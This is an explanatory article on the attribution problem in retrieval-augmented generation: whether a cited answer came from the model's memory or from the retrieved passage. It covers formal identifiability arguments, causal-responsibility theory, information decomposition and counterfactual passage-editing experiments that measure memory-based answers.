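# Memory or retrieved text? The attribution blind spot in retrieval-augmented generation

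## What does it mean for an answer to come from memory or from a retrieved document?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents relevant to a question and places them in a language model's prompt, and the model then writes an answer. Search engines, customer-support tools and medical question-answering systems use RAG, largely because people can check and correct a document far more easily than they can a model. But a model that receives a document can still answer from what it learned in training, and if the two agree, the reader sees the same words either way. Yu, Xing and colleagues named this problem in *The Attribution Blind Spot* (May 2026).

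Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of France, and the model answers "Paris". The user then asks again with a passage in the prompt that contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", and the model gives the same answer. The model didn't need the passage to answer, but it may still have used it the second time, so the answer alone doesn't show whether it came from memory or from the passage.

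### Retrieval and memory

A RAG system starts with a query, usually the user's question as typed. A search program compares the query with a store of passages and returns the closest matches. The software puts these passages and the question into one prompt, often with an instruction to cite the passages by number. The model then generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

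*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) tests a typical system. Wallat and colleagues split Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens, with the page title at the start of each. For every question, a keyword search picked 30 passages, a neural ranking model reordered them, and the top five went to Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for retrieval-augmented generation. Cohere's prompt has the model predict which passages are relevant, predict which ones it should cite, write the answer without citations, and then write it again with them. The model picks its citations before it writes the answer, but the procedure doesn't force the answer to depend on the passages it picked. Other systems write the answer first and then search for a supporting passage. Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design, because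 the system finds the passage too late for it to have influenced the answer.

Parametric memory is what the model can state from its trained weights alone. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts so that the model predicts text better. When a fact recurs often in the training text, the model becomes able to reproduce it, but the weights do not record which pages it came from. Retrieved context is the documents placed in the prompt for one question. It affects only that answer and does not change the weights.

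Training data and retrieval stores overlap a great deal because developers draw on the same texts for both. Wikipedia is a standard source for each, and Yu and colleagues describe such overlap as common. Two measurements give some idea of its size. *LENS* (2026) tested a search system of that name on 150 questions about Wikipedia. The system answered 43.3% exactly right when it could search the whole encyclopedia, and a model given no text answered 38.7%. The gap is narrow partly because the system found only 45% of the supporting facts, so the figures don't prove that retrieval is useless, but they do show how many Wikipedia questions a model can answer from memory alone. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took 425 answers containing a number, typically a year, that also appeared in the retrieved passages. They asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the same questions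 without the passages, and it still produced the number for 220 of them.

For other material the overlap is probably much smaller. Mallen and others (2023), cited by Abbas and colleagues, found that memory is enough for popular subjects but fails for rare ones. The model's memory should hold little of what is in a firm's unpublished handbook or a page written after training ended, although even a new page will repeat old facts.

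### What researchers can measure inside a model

Since the words are the same either way, researchers have looked for a difference in the computation that produces them. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 48 in the larger Qwen2.5-14B. At each layer, the model computes a vector of thousands of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token position. It uses the last layer's hidden state to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

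Suppose a model assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.90 without the passage and 0.98 with it (invented figures). It prints the same answer both times, but the probability and the hidden states that led to it differ. Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can measure both differences. Computational Reality Monitoring (CRM), the detector that Yu and colleagues proposed in May, uses the difference between the hidden states of two such runs.

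A detector turns measurements like these into a score, and researchers usually evaluate it by its AUC. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive case, say an answer that came from memory, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case, say an answer that came from the document. A detector with an AUC of 0.5 does no better than guessing, while one with an AUC of 0.8 ranks the pair correctly four times out of five. Because the AUC measures only ranking, a detector with a respectable AUC can still raise more false alarms than true ones when memory answers are rare. Interpreting an AUC also requires knowing what the researchers counted as a positive case, which differs considerably between studies in this field.

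### Four questions about one answer

In an October 2026 paper with the same main title and a new subtitle, Yu and colleagues distinguish between training history, textual support, contribution and behavioural choice. The distinction matters because it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

Exposure refers to whether a document was in the model's training data. Documents that were in it are called members, and the rest are called non-members. Exposure makes an answer from memory possible but doesn't establish that the model used memory. In an appendix to the May paper, Yu and colleagues point out that a model may process a member document from the prompt like any other text, and that a non-member document may resemble the training data closely enough to trigger recall. In the Paris case, for example, a page about France written today would be a non-member for every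 existing model, but practically all of them could name the capital without it.

A passage supports a claim if the two agree in content, whatever produced the claim. A person can judge this by comparing them. Automated checks usually use a natural language inference model, a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another. The passage about France supports the answer "Paris" even if it had no effect on the model that wrote the answer.

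The source of an answer is whichever of the two, memory or context, governed it. This is what people usually want to know, but it is hard to define. A counterfactual definition, which counts the passage as the source if the answer would have been different without it, fails when memory and the passage are each enough to produce the answer. The model answers "Paris" with or without the Paris passage, so under this definition the passage is never the source, even in a run where the model copied the word from it. Memory and the passage may also both raise the probability of "Paris", in which case saying that one of them "governed" the answer simplifies a matter of degree. Researchers who want a clean label therefore have to change the situation so that memory and the passage lead to different answers.

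Choice is whether the model follows the passage or its memory when they disagree. In the October paper, Yu and colleagues replace the passage naming Paris with one naming Rome. A model that now answers "Rome" has followed the passage, and one that still answers "Paris" has followed its memory, so the answer alone distinguishes the two. This shows how the model behaves under conflict but, as Yu and colleagues note, it does not identify the source of the earlier answer, when both pointed to Paris. A model that switches to "Rome" may have answered "Paris" from memory when nothing contradicted it. Keeping "Paris" does not prove that the earlier answer came from memory either. Abbas and colleagues, who use such edits to label answers, concede that a model might use a passage and yet resist a false edit to it.

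### Correct and faithful citations

Most users encounter the problem in citations. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. They call it faithful if the system also retrieved that document and the document had a causal effect on the statement. A citation is post-rationalised if the document supports the statement but did not influence it.

Their example uses Germany and Berlin, but it works equally well with France. The prompt contains two passages, one stating that Paris is the capital of France and one praising the nightlife in Paris. If the model takes the answer from the passage about the capital and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model already has the answer and cites that passage because the wording matches, the citation is post-rationalised, though the output is identical. If it cites the nightlife passage because the word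 "Paris" occurs there, the citation is wrong, and a reader who checks it will notice.

Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is abstract, and they derive two tests that any faithful citation should pass. First, adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation as long as the answer stays the same. Second, if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, either the statement or the process behind it should change, for instance by falling back on memory. Allowing for a change in process takes away much of the second test's practical use, because an observer who has only the text cannot tell whether a model that keeps answering "Paris" after the edit ignored the passage all along or relied on it before and has now switched to memory.

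Many papers use "faithfulness" to mean that the retrieved documents support the answer, which Wallat and colleagues call correctness. A system with a high published faithfulness score may therefore never have been tested for whether its documents influenced its answers.

### The psychology behind the name

Yu and colleagues took their approach from *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993), a review in *Psychological Bulletin* of how people work out where their memories come from. An encyclopedia entry, also titled *Source Monitoring*, lists everyday cases, such as deciding whether one took one's medication or only thought about taking it, or telling a joke to the person one heard it from. *Memory Source Monitoring and Eyewitness Testimony* (Lindsay, 1994) applied the idea to witnesses, who must separate their memory of an event from their memory of other information about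 it.

The theory's main claim is that people infer a memory's origin from its qualities, because the memory carries no label stating where it came from. They mostly do this quickly and without noticing. Yu and colleagues adapted the part of the theory about telling perceived events from imagined ones, which is called reality monitoring. Memories of perceived events tend to have more sensory and contextual detail, while memories of imagined events tend to have more traces of the mental effort that produced them. For example, someone who took the pill may recall the cold water and the light in the kitchen, while someone who only meant to take it may recall planning the morning. This inference can be wrong. Johnson and colleagues discuss errors such as absorbing fiction into fact and cryptomnesia, in which a person mistakes a remembered idea for a new one of their own.

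The idea that a state may bear marks of how it arose, even when its content doesn't help identify its origin, carries over to language models, but much else does not. A person monitoring a source compares memories after the event, whereas in RAG the document is still in the prompt while the model writes. Parametric memory is also not much like imagination, because it too began as text that somebody supplied. It is closer to the memory of Lindsay's witness, who saw an accident and also read about it in the newspaper, than to that of someone who dreamt it. In CRM, the model does no monitoring. An outside observer runs it with and without the document, which nobody can do with a human witness.

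A closer equivalent of the human task is to ask the model where its answer came from. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) did this with four open models. Each model saw a one-sentence document, answered a question, and then had to name its source as either "context" or "knowledge". In the paper's illustration, the model answers "Paris" both times, but reports "context" when the document is about the capital of France and "knowledge" when it is about the capital of Canada. These reports are limited evidence that a model can identify the source it used, because the instructions told the models to use a relevant document whenever there was one. A model could therefore produce the expected report by detecting that a relevant document was present. The paper leaves open whether the internal state behind the reports reflects the availability of evidence, its use, or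 both.

### Who is misled

Abbas and colleagues observe that to cite a passage is to claim both that its content supports the answer and that the answer came from it. The reader can check only the first claim. For a single plain fact, that check seems to be enough, because if a reliable passage names Paris as the capital, the answer is right wherever the model got it. The check is less adequate when the retrieved passages disagree, because a model that starts from its memory and cites whatever matches will pass over the passages that don't, and the reader never learns of them. It is even less adequate in law and medicine, the fields that worry Wallat and colleagues, where the documents are complex and a reader may take a citation as a sign that the system worked through them. Agreement between the answer and the cited passage may also be weaker evidence than it appears, since if the model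 learned the fact from the same Wikipedia page it now cites, the reader has only one source for it.

The operator who maintains the documents is also affected. An operator who corrects a dosage or a tax rate expects the model's answers to change with it. Months of answers that matched the old document don't guarantee this, because the model could have produced them all from memory. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) offers some reassurance. It tested six models on 87 medical questions with the up-to-date document in the prompt, and four models gave the current answer to all 87 while the other two did so for 86. This was a favourable setting, with one matching document per question, and the study mainly examines the opposite failure, in which an outdated document overrides an answer the model would otherwise have got right. In law, software and policy, the rate of that failure ranged from 17%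 to 91%. An operator needs a model that uses corrected documents and disregards outdated ones, but can't tell whether it will do either from answers where the document and the model's memory agree.

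## Why can the text alone not show which source was used?

An operator who logs every question, retrieved passage and answer may still be unable to tell which answers came from the model's memory, and logging more of them doesn't help. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if different values of it would lead to different data, at least on average. When memory and the passage agree, the source of an answer is not identifiable from the log, because either would lead to the same answer.

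### The formal argument

Yu and colleagues state the problem formally in an appendix to their October paper. S is the source that governed an answer, either the context (C) or the model's parameters (P), meaning its memory. The record O = (q, c, y) consists of the query, the context and the answer. If two causal models give the same probability distribution over O but differ in S, then no statistic of O identifies S. A statistic is anything computed from the record, such as a word-overlap score, a classifier's verdict or a human reader's judgment.

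Let T be any test that classifies a record as "context" or "memory". The probability that T returns "context" is the sum of p(O) over the records it classifies that way. Both causal models give the same p(O), so this sum has the same value, r, under both. Suppose that the context governs every answer in one model and memory governs every answer in the other. T is then right with probability r in the first and 1 − r in the second. These add up to 1, so a test that is right more than half the time in one model is right less than half the time in the other. For n independent records, the joint distribution is the product of n copies of p(O), which is also the same under both models, so the proof also covers tests that use the whole log.

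Two simple programs can satisfy the premise. One copies the capital named in the passage, while the other ignores the passage and looks up the country in a stored table. If the passages and the table are accurate, the programs produce identical logs.

The premise won't always hold exactly for real language models. A model that copies may reproduce a misprint or an odd date format from the passage, which would be evidence that it read the passage. The argument is therefore strongest for short, common answers like "Paris", and weaker for long ones, which have more chances to differ. The argument is also limited to what a log contains, and a researcher with access to the model can get past that limit. If a model always picks the most probable next token, its weights, the question and the passage together determine every hidden state in the run. A disagreement about the source is then about how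 one particular network works, and the network contains evidence that the log leaves out.

### The argument in numbers

Suppose an auditor believes, before seeing an answer, that there is a 0.9 probability that the model will take it from the passage. Suppose also that the model would answer "Paris" with probability 0.98 from either source. (All the figures in this example are invented.) When the model answers "Paris", Bayes' theorem gives the updated probability that it used the context:

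P(C | "Paris") = (0.9 × 0.98) / (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.9

The 0.98s cancel, as any two equal values would. An auditor who now reports a 90% chance that the answer came from the passage is repeating their starting assumption.

Now suppose the passage names Rome, and the model would answer "Rome" with probability 0.98 from the context and 0.01 from memory. If it answers "Rome", the probability that it used the context rises to 0.882 / 0.883, or about 0.999. Suppose also that it would answer "Paris" with probability 0.01 from the context and 0.98 from memory. If it answers "Paris", the probability that it used the context falls to 0.009 / 0.107, or about 0.08, so the auditor learns a lot from either answer.

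But the auditor learns only about the run with the Rome passage. The 0.999 would apply to the earlier run only if the model chose its source in the same way whatever the passage said, and models seem too erratic for that. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models statements that contradicted what the models had memorised, on subjects including world capitals. Rephrasing the question could by itself change a model's reliance on memory by as much as 80 percentage points, so changing the passage may well change it too.

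An operator might give up on individual answers and ask only what share of them come from the context. Call this share λ. If each answer comes from one source or the other, the distribution of answers is a mixture:

p(y) = λ p_C(y) + (1 − λ) p_P(y)

Fisher information measures how much an answer can be expected to tell us about λ. The derivative of log p(y) with respect to λ is (p_C(y) − p_P(y)) / p(y), and the Fisher information is the average of its square:

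I(λ) = Σ (p_C(y) − p_P(y))² / p(y), summed over all possible answers y

An unbiased estimate of λ from n independent answers has a standard error of at least 1 / √(n I(λ)). The term in the sum is zero for any answer to which both distributions assign the same probability. The table gives three cases with λ = 0.9, again with invented probabilities.

| Case | Answers from context | Answers from memory | Fisher information | Answers needed for a standard error of 0.03 |
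|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage names Paris, both sources equally reliable | Paris 0.98, other 0.02 | Paris 0.98, other 0.02 | 0 | No number is enough |
| Passage names Paris, memory slightly less reliable | Paris 0.98, other 0.02 | Paris 0.95, other 0.05 | 0.04 | About 28,000 |
| Passage names Rome | Rome 0.98, Paris 0.01, other 0.01 | Rome 0.01, Paris 0.98, other 0.01 | 9.86 | 113 |

In the Rome case, the answer "Rome" contributes 0.97² / 0.883, or about 1.07, and "Paris" contributes 0.97² / 0.107, or about 8.79. The operator learns more from "Paris", the rarer answer, because memory usually produces that answer.

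The middle row is probably the most realistic. In theory, the share is identifiable in that case, but estimating it accurately requires knowing both error rates very precisely. If memory's true error rate is 0.05 and the operator believes it is 0.04, the estimate of λ is 0.85 instead of 0.90, however long the log is. For any single answer of "Paris", the probability that it came from the context would still be only 0.903.

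### When either source would have been enough

These calculations assume that each answer has one source, even if nobody knows which. That may be wrong if memory and the passage were each enough to produce "Paris", the case in which a counterfactual definition of the source fails. Lawyers use the same kind of definition when they ask whether a harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls this perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases. When either memory or the passage alone would have produced "Paris", the test wrongly implies that neither caused the answer.

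Philosophers call this situation overdetermination, a standard problem in the study of actual causation, which asks what caused a particular event. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, compare two forests in which two people each drop a lit match. Either match alone is enough to burn down the first forest, while the fire spreads in the second only if both matches fall. The but-for test counts each match as a cause in the second forest but finds no cause in the first.

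Halpern and Pearl solve this by looking for dependence under a contingency. If one match had not fallen, the fire would have depended on the other, so each match is a cause. By the same reasoning, the passage and memory are both causes of the Paris answer. Halpern later changed the definition. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), two things that are each sufficient form a single joint cause, and each is only a part of it. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) works through a fire started by lightning and an arsonist and likewise gets one joint cause and no individual ones.

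Under both versions, the answer to "passage or memory?" is "both", but the variable S has no value for that. Adding that value, or replacing S with a percentage, would not make the text-based tests work, because the proof doesn't assume that S has only two values.

It is less clear whether language models work this way. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of two neurons that can each push a third close to its maximum. Removing either one barely changes the third, so a researcher who removes components one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Trained networks contain a lot of redundancy, and developers can often prune them without losing much performance. But Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Several causes of one effect in a network usually add up, so each makes a measurable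 difference.

### Is "the source" one fact, a matter of degree, or ill-defined?

The best case for a single fact is the story of two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle without her throw, so her throw isn't a cause under the but-for test, yet everyone would say that Suzy broke the bottle. A causal model that contains only the two throws and the bottle can't explain why, because it has the same structure as the forest example, where either match is enough to start the fire. Halpern and Pearl add a variable for whether each rock hits, which distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's.

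A language model could similarly copy "Paris" from the passage while the components that would have recalled it stay inactive because the copying has already supplied the answer. The passage would then be the source and memory only a backup. Researchers have found attention heads (components that move information between token positions) that take over when others are disabled, so at least some parts of these networks act as backups, like Billy. But if both routes contribute to the answer, this argument no longer identifies a single source.

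When memory and the retrieved passage are each sufficient for the answer, we can still ask how much each contributed. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines a degree of responsibility as 1 / (k + 1), where k is the number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. In an election won 6–5, each winning vote is decisive, so each of those voters has a responsibility of 1. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. For memory and the passage, k is 1, so each gets 1/2. They would get the same scores even if the passage had a much stronger effect than memory, because the formula counts changes and ignores their size.

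Probabilities can show the size of each source's effect, but not how to divide an increase that either source could have produced. Suppose the probability of "Paris" is 0.01 with neither source, 0.90 with memory alone, 0.95 with the passage alone and 0.98 with both (invented figures). Removing the passage then lowers the probability by 0.08, and removing memory lowers it by 0.03. Together the sources add 0.97, so either could have provided the remaining 0.86. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages over the two orders in which the sources could be added and gives 0.51 to the passage and 0.46 to memory. This is a reasonable convention, but another rule would divide the 0.86 differently, and no measurement could show which rule is correct. In practice, as Mueller points out, researchers often apply a cutoff to such effects, which reduces them to a yes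 or no again.

People can also easily confuse a degree of contribution with a degree of confidence. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes a firing squad of ten in which one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. Each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10, because blame averages responsibility over the possibilities for who has the live bullet. Like the 1/10, the auditor's 0.9 reflects uncertainty about one fact, whereas the Shapley figure of 0.51 is a share of contribution. If a tool displayed "90% context" beside an answer, the figure could mean either, and users would probably not know which.

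One reason to call the question ill-defined is that causation has many definitions. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) cites nine works that define actual causation. Even within the Halpern-Pearl approach, as *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) explains, an event can be a cause in one causal model and not in another, so the answer depends on how the system is divided into parts. Rocks and matches are already separate objects, but a model's memory and reading are not separate parts, because the same weights that store the fact about Paris also let the model read the passage. A passage can also prompt recall. A page about nightlife in Paris that doesn't state what the capital of France is may still make the model more likely to remember it, and whether to call that answer contextual or parametric is partly a choice of terminology.

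None of these positions seems right for every answer. If one route is inactive, the answer has a single source. If both routes add to the answer's probability, each contributes a share, though the shares depend on a convention. The objection about definitions is most serious when the passage triggers recall, because an investigator could know everything about the run and still not know whether to call the source memory or retrieved text. Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by narrowing the question. For example, Abbas and colleagues define the source by what the model does when they edit the passages, and they label a single value in the answer instead of the whole claim.

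### Dividing the information instead of the cause

In information theory, partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, divides the information that two sources jointly provide about a target into four parts. Two are unique, one to each source. Another is redundant, meaning that either source provides it, and the last is synergistic, meaning that it is available only from both sources together. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) illustrates this with a target made of separate pieces. Only one source contains the first piece, so that information is unique. Both contain the second, so it is redundant. The third is synergistic because one source has a scrambled copy and the other has the key, and neither is useful alone.

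All four parts have counterparts in retrieval. Synergy, for example, occurs when a passage states that a painter was born in the French capital and the model has to supply the name "Paris" from memory. Let C be the answer that the passage supports, M the answer in memory and Y the answer that the model gives. The total information is

I(Y; C, M) = unique to C + unique to M + redundant + synergistic

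If C and M always agree, anyone who knows M learns nothing more about Y from C, so the information unique to C and the synergy must both be zero. By symmetry, the information unique to M is also zero. All the information C and M give about Y is therefore redundant, both for the program that copies the passage and for the program that looks up its table. The decomposition describes the ambiguity precisely but can't resolve it, because it uses only the joint distribution of C, M and Y, which is the same for both programs. As with Fisher information, the useful data are the cases where C and M disagree. If a researcher edits the passages so that C is independent of M, and the model always follows the passage, all the information becomes unique to C.

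The published applications of information decomposition address somewhat different problems. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that take images and text, both of which a researcher can vary. *RAG-GNN* (2026), which describes a medical system that combines retrieved documents with a graph, is closer. It reports that 95.6% of the predictive information is common to the documents and the graph, with 6.2% unique to retrieval, 0.1% unique to the graph and 0.4% synergistic. These figures add up to 102.3%, so they can't all be parts of one total. The method also sets the shared part, or redundancy, equal to the smaller of the two sources' information. This is the largest value it could take, so a high figure is partly a result of the method. There is no agreed alternative, and *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information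 Decomposition* (2026) acknowledges that redundancy has been hard to define and compute.

Another difficulty with a language model is that nobody can observe M directly. The closest substitute is the answer the model gives without the passage, but memory may contribute something different when the passage is present.

Another possibility is to remove the overlap. *Zero-RAG* (2025) proposes deleting passages from the document store whose contents the model already knows, mainly to reduce the resources retrieval uses and the distraction to the model. If the deletion worked perfectly, a correct answer that matched one of the remaining passages would be unlikely to have come from memory. However, the system would have no document to cite for anything the model already knew.

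### What further observations can reveal

Anyone who wants to go beyond the text has to add something to the record, and there are four main ways to do it.

The simplest test is to remove the passage and ask again. This estimates how likely the model is to produce the answer from memory, which the auditor previously had to assume. If the model answers "Paris" without the passage only 2% of the time, the auditor's probability that the original answer used the context rises from 0.9 to about 0.998. Removal can therefore give strong evidence that the model needed the passage. It can't show that an answer came from memory, because a model that knows the answer may still take it from the passage. Of the 220 answers that Qwen2.5-7B could also produce without the passages, 191 switched to the false value when Abbas and colleagues edited the passages. They suggest that removal is a poor test of origin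 because it removes support for every possible answer at once, whereas an edit makes the model choose between two answers.

Editing the passage to contradict the model's memory forces a choice between the two, but the result depends on the edit. Abbas and colleagues found that models kept the original date more often when the false one was further from it, presumably because an absurd date is easier to reject. Anyone using an edit to infer the source in the original run should therefore choose a plausible false value. Even then, the inference depends on the assumption that the model treats both passages alike.

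Hidden states add information about the original run. If copying and recalling leave different hidden states, the two causal models no longer give the same distribution over a record that includes those states, and the proof doesn't apply. However, researchers lack labelled examples. To learn what copying looks like, they need runs in which the model is known to have copied, and these usually come from conflicts between the sources or from questions that only one source can answer. The same signs may not appear when both sources are available and agree. In their May paper, Yu and colleagues accept that hidden-state differences between groups of documents don't prove which source any individual answer came from, and they call for experiments that force a model to use one source or the other.

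The fourth option is to change the hidden states. Afendulev and colleagues did this with the cache, the stored vectors through which a model refers back to text it has already processed. They paired runs that had the same question and answer but different documents, one supporting the answer and the other irrelevant or neutral, and copied the cache for the question and answer from one run into the other. When they then asked where the answer had come from, all four models gave the report that went with the copied cache in every eligible case, even though the prompt still contained the original document. Removing or replacing the document after the model had answered never changed the report. Identical words can therefore leave different internal states that affect what the model does next, though these states may reflect only whether a relevant document was present.

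A more direct experiment would disable the components that copy from the passage, then those that recall from memory, and then both. If the model still answered "Paris" after each of the first two changes but not after the third, each route would have been sufficient on its own. Yu and colleagues caution that such interventions alter the computation, so their results describe the altered run. The results would also be the same whether both routes had been active in the original run or one had been a backup that took over only when the other was disabled. As with checking whether Suzy's or Billy's rock hit the bottle, the researcher would have to check whether the recall components were active in the undisturbed run.

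## How often do models answer from memory while citing a document?

The most direct way to count answers from memory is to give the model a passage that contradicts its memory. In a method called counterfactual value substitution, Abbas and colleagues replace a value in the retrieved passages with a false one, ask the question again and check which value the model gives. Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers they could label kept the original value. These figures depend heavily on how the passages are edited, and they don't quite measure where the model's answer before the edit came from.

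### One question, asked twice

One example uses the question of when Apple made the first iPhone. In the first run, the model reads five passages and writes an answer containing the year 2007. Software looks for a number that occurs in both the answer and the passages, and finds 2007. It skips any number that also occurs in the question, because it can't edit the question and the model could read the true value there. It then replaces 2007 with a false value, 1967, throughout the passages and their titles, and the model answers again. This time, Qwen2.5-7B writes that the first iPhone came out on June 29, 1967, and cites two passages. The answer gets the label "contextual" because it contains the false value.

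The same model answered from memory when asked when the Seljuk Empire began. The edit had removed 1037 from every passage, and the edited passages gave 1866 instead, but the model answered 1037 and cited two of them. The procedure labels this answer "parametric". It normally discards an answer as undetermined if it contains neither the original value nor the edited one, or if it contains both. Between 19% and 24% of the records were undetermined.

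A label applies to one value, not the whole answer. When asked who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, Qwen2.5-7B named Jerry Reed and dated the film to 1977, although the edited passages gave the year as 1952. The "parametric" label applies only to the unrequested date. The actor's name, which answered the question, could have come from the model's memory or the passages.

### The measured rates

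Abbas and colleagues ran the test on 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for answers of a few sentences. They used five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt included two example answers with citations. The models always chose the most probable next token, so only the edit could make a second answer differ from the first.

| Model | Labelled answers that kept the original value | Rate | 95% interval | Of these, answers with a citation |
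|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% | 66 of 70 |

Within the Qwen family, the rate rises with size, though most of the evidence comes from the smallest and largest models, and the rates for the 3B and 7B models are indistinguishable. The rate probably rises because larger models have memorized more facts. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original value in 13.2% of the cases where it could also produce that value without the passages, but in only 2.9% of the cases where it couldn't. Llama's rate is almost twice that of the Qwen model nearest to it in size, so size doesn't fully explain the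 rate. The study includes only one Llama model, which makes it hard to tell what causes the difference.

In the four models above 1.5B, between 89% and 100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, compared with 93% to 98% of the answers from the passages. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing from a citation about whether an answer came from memory or the passages. In the edited run, a reader who checked an answer from memory against the cited passage would find a different date there. In ordinary use the passage is unedited, so the dates would match even though the model had answered from memory.

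The rates apply mainly to years and other numbers in short factual answers. Abbas and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B on ELI5, which asks for long explanations, and found a rate of 4.5%. On QAMPARI, which asks for lists, the rate was 2.4%. These two rates come from only four and three answers, respectively, because few responses contained a number to edit.

The method has a predecessor in question answering. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, swapped names as well as numbers. In one passage about the First World War they changed the country on which the United States declared war from Germany to Taiwan, and the model still answered "Germany". They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly with the unedited passage, and calculated a memorisation ratio:

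M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of answers that give the original name, and p_s is the share that give the substitute. Abbas and colleagues' rate has the same form. On questions that resembled the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Longpre and colleagues had fine-tuned these T5 models on questions from the same collection, so the high ratios don't carry over to a general-purpose model. In one comparison, the ratio was 29.5% on the training questions but 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not occur in the training set.

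Longpre and colleagues also found that models relied more on memory when the passages they saw in training often lacked the answer. These models had learned that passages are unreliable, which might be one reason model families differ. Training on edited passages had the opposite effect and cut the 29.5% to 2.6%.

Their results also give a reason to worry about the discarded answers. Of the 40 answers they examined that matched neither the original name nor the substitute, almost half were inventions that didn't appear in the passage. An edit can thus disrupt a model's answer without producing either the remembered name or the one in the passage. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that their rates would be biased if the undetermined cases differ systematically from the rest, which their method can't check.

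### How the edit changes the count

Abbas and colleagues normally moved a date by 18 to 40 years. For Qwen2.5-7B this gave the 8.2% in the table, but the rate was 4.6% for shifts of two to five years and 16.3% for shifts of 120 to 200. For Qwen2.5-14B the corresponding rates were 8.5%, 13.3% and 17.6%. Because rejecting an impossible date is good judgement, they describe the rate as resistance to contradicting evidence, and regard the two-to-five-year edits as the closest to measuring the source of an answer.

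In the Seljuk example, the software changed 1037 to 1866, centuries after the empire had ended, because it treats only numbers between 1600 and 2029 as years and multiplies any others by some factor. A model could reject that date with only rough knowledge of the period. Such cases are rare. Removing them, along with other errors in finding and replacing numbers, lowers the rate for Qwen2.5-7B only from 8.2% to 8.0%.

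Small edits, however, tend to miss answers from memory. If a passage gives a date three years off, the new date is believable, so a model that originally answered from memory may switch to it. Large edits count some answers that the model took from the passage as answers from memory. There may be no size of edit that avoids both errors.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate also rose with the number of demonstrations in the prompt, from 5.4% with none to 8.2% with two and 12.6% with four. Abbas and colleagues suggest that demonstrations make the model cite more readily, which gives it more citable claims to get wrong. This doesn't seem to fully explain the rise, because extra claims would also increase the total from which the percentage is calculated. Varying the number of retrieved passages between one and ten made no significant difference.

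The largest correction fixed a mistake in the first version of the test, which edited the text of each passage but not its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might then give the year as 2029. A model that answered "2016" could have read it in the title, but the test counted the answer as coming from memory. Depending on the condition, 31% to 95% of the supposed memory answers had the true value still visible in a title or in the question. After the correction, the rate of memory answers fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. On QAMPARI it fell from 16.2% to 2.4%. The old rates were all between 12% and 22%, and Abbas and colleagues at first took this consistency for a real finding.

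Replacing one number in a passage may leave other clues to the original value. If an edited passage about the iPhone still mentions that its successor followed a year later, in 2008, the model can work out the true date by subtraction. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original value in six cases where it couldn't produce that value without the passages. Clues like this may explain those cases, or the passage may have helped the model recall something it couldn't recall unaided.

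### Answers that object to the passage

Qwen2.5-14B often reported the edited value but questioned it, a response the procedure did not account for. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the edited year, 2029, and added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. Abbas and colleagues call an answer conflict-flagged if the model reports the edited value, also gives the value it remembers, and objects to the source. Qwen2.5-14B gave 140 such answers, or 25.7% of its records. Llama gave five, Qwen2.5-7B gave one, and the smaller models gave none.

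About four fifths of these objections were to ordinary years that conflicted only with what the model had learned, not to impossible future dates. Qwen2.5-14B objected in 43 cases even with edits of two to five years, which never produced an impossible date.

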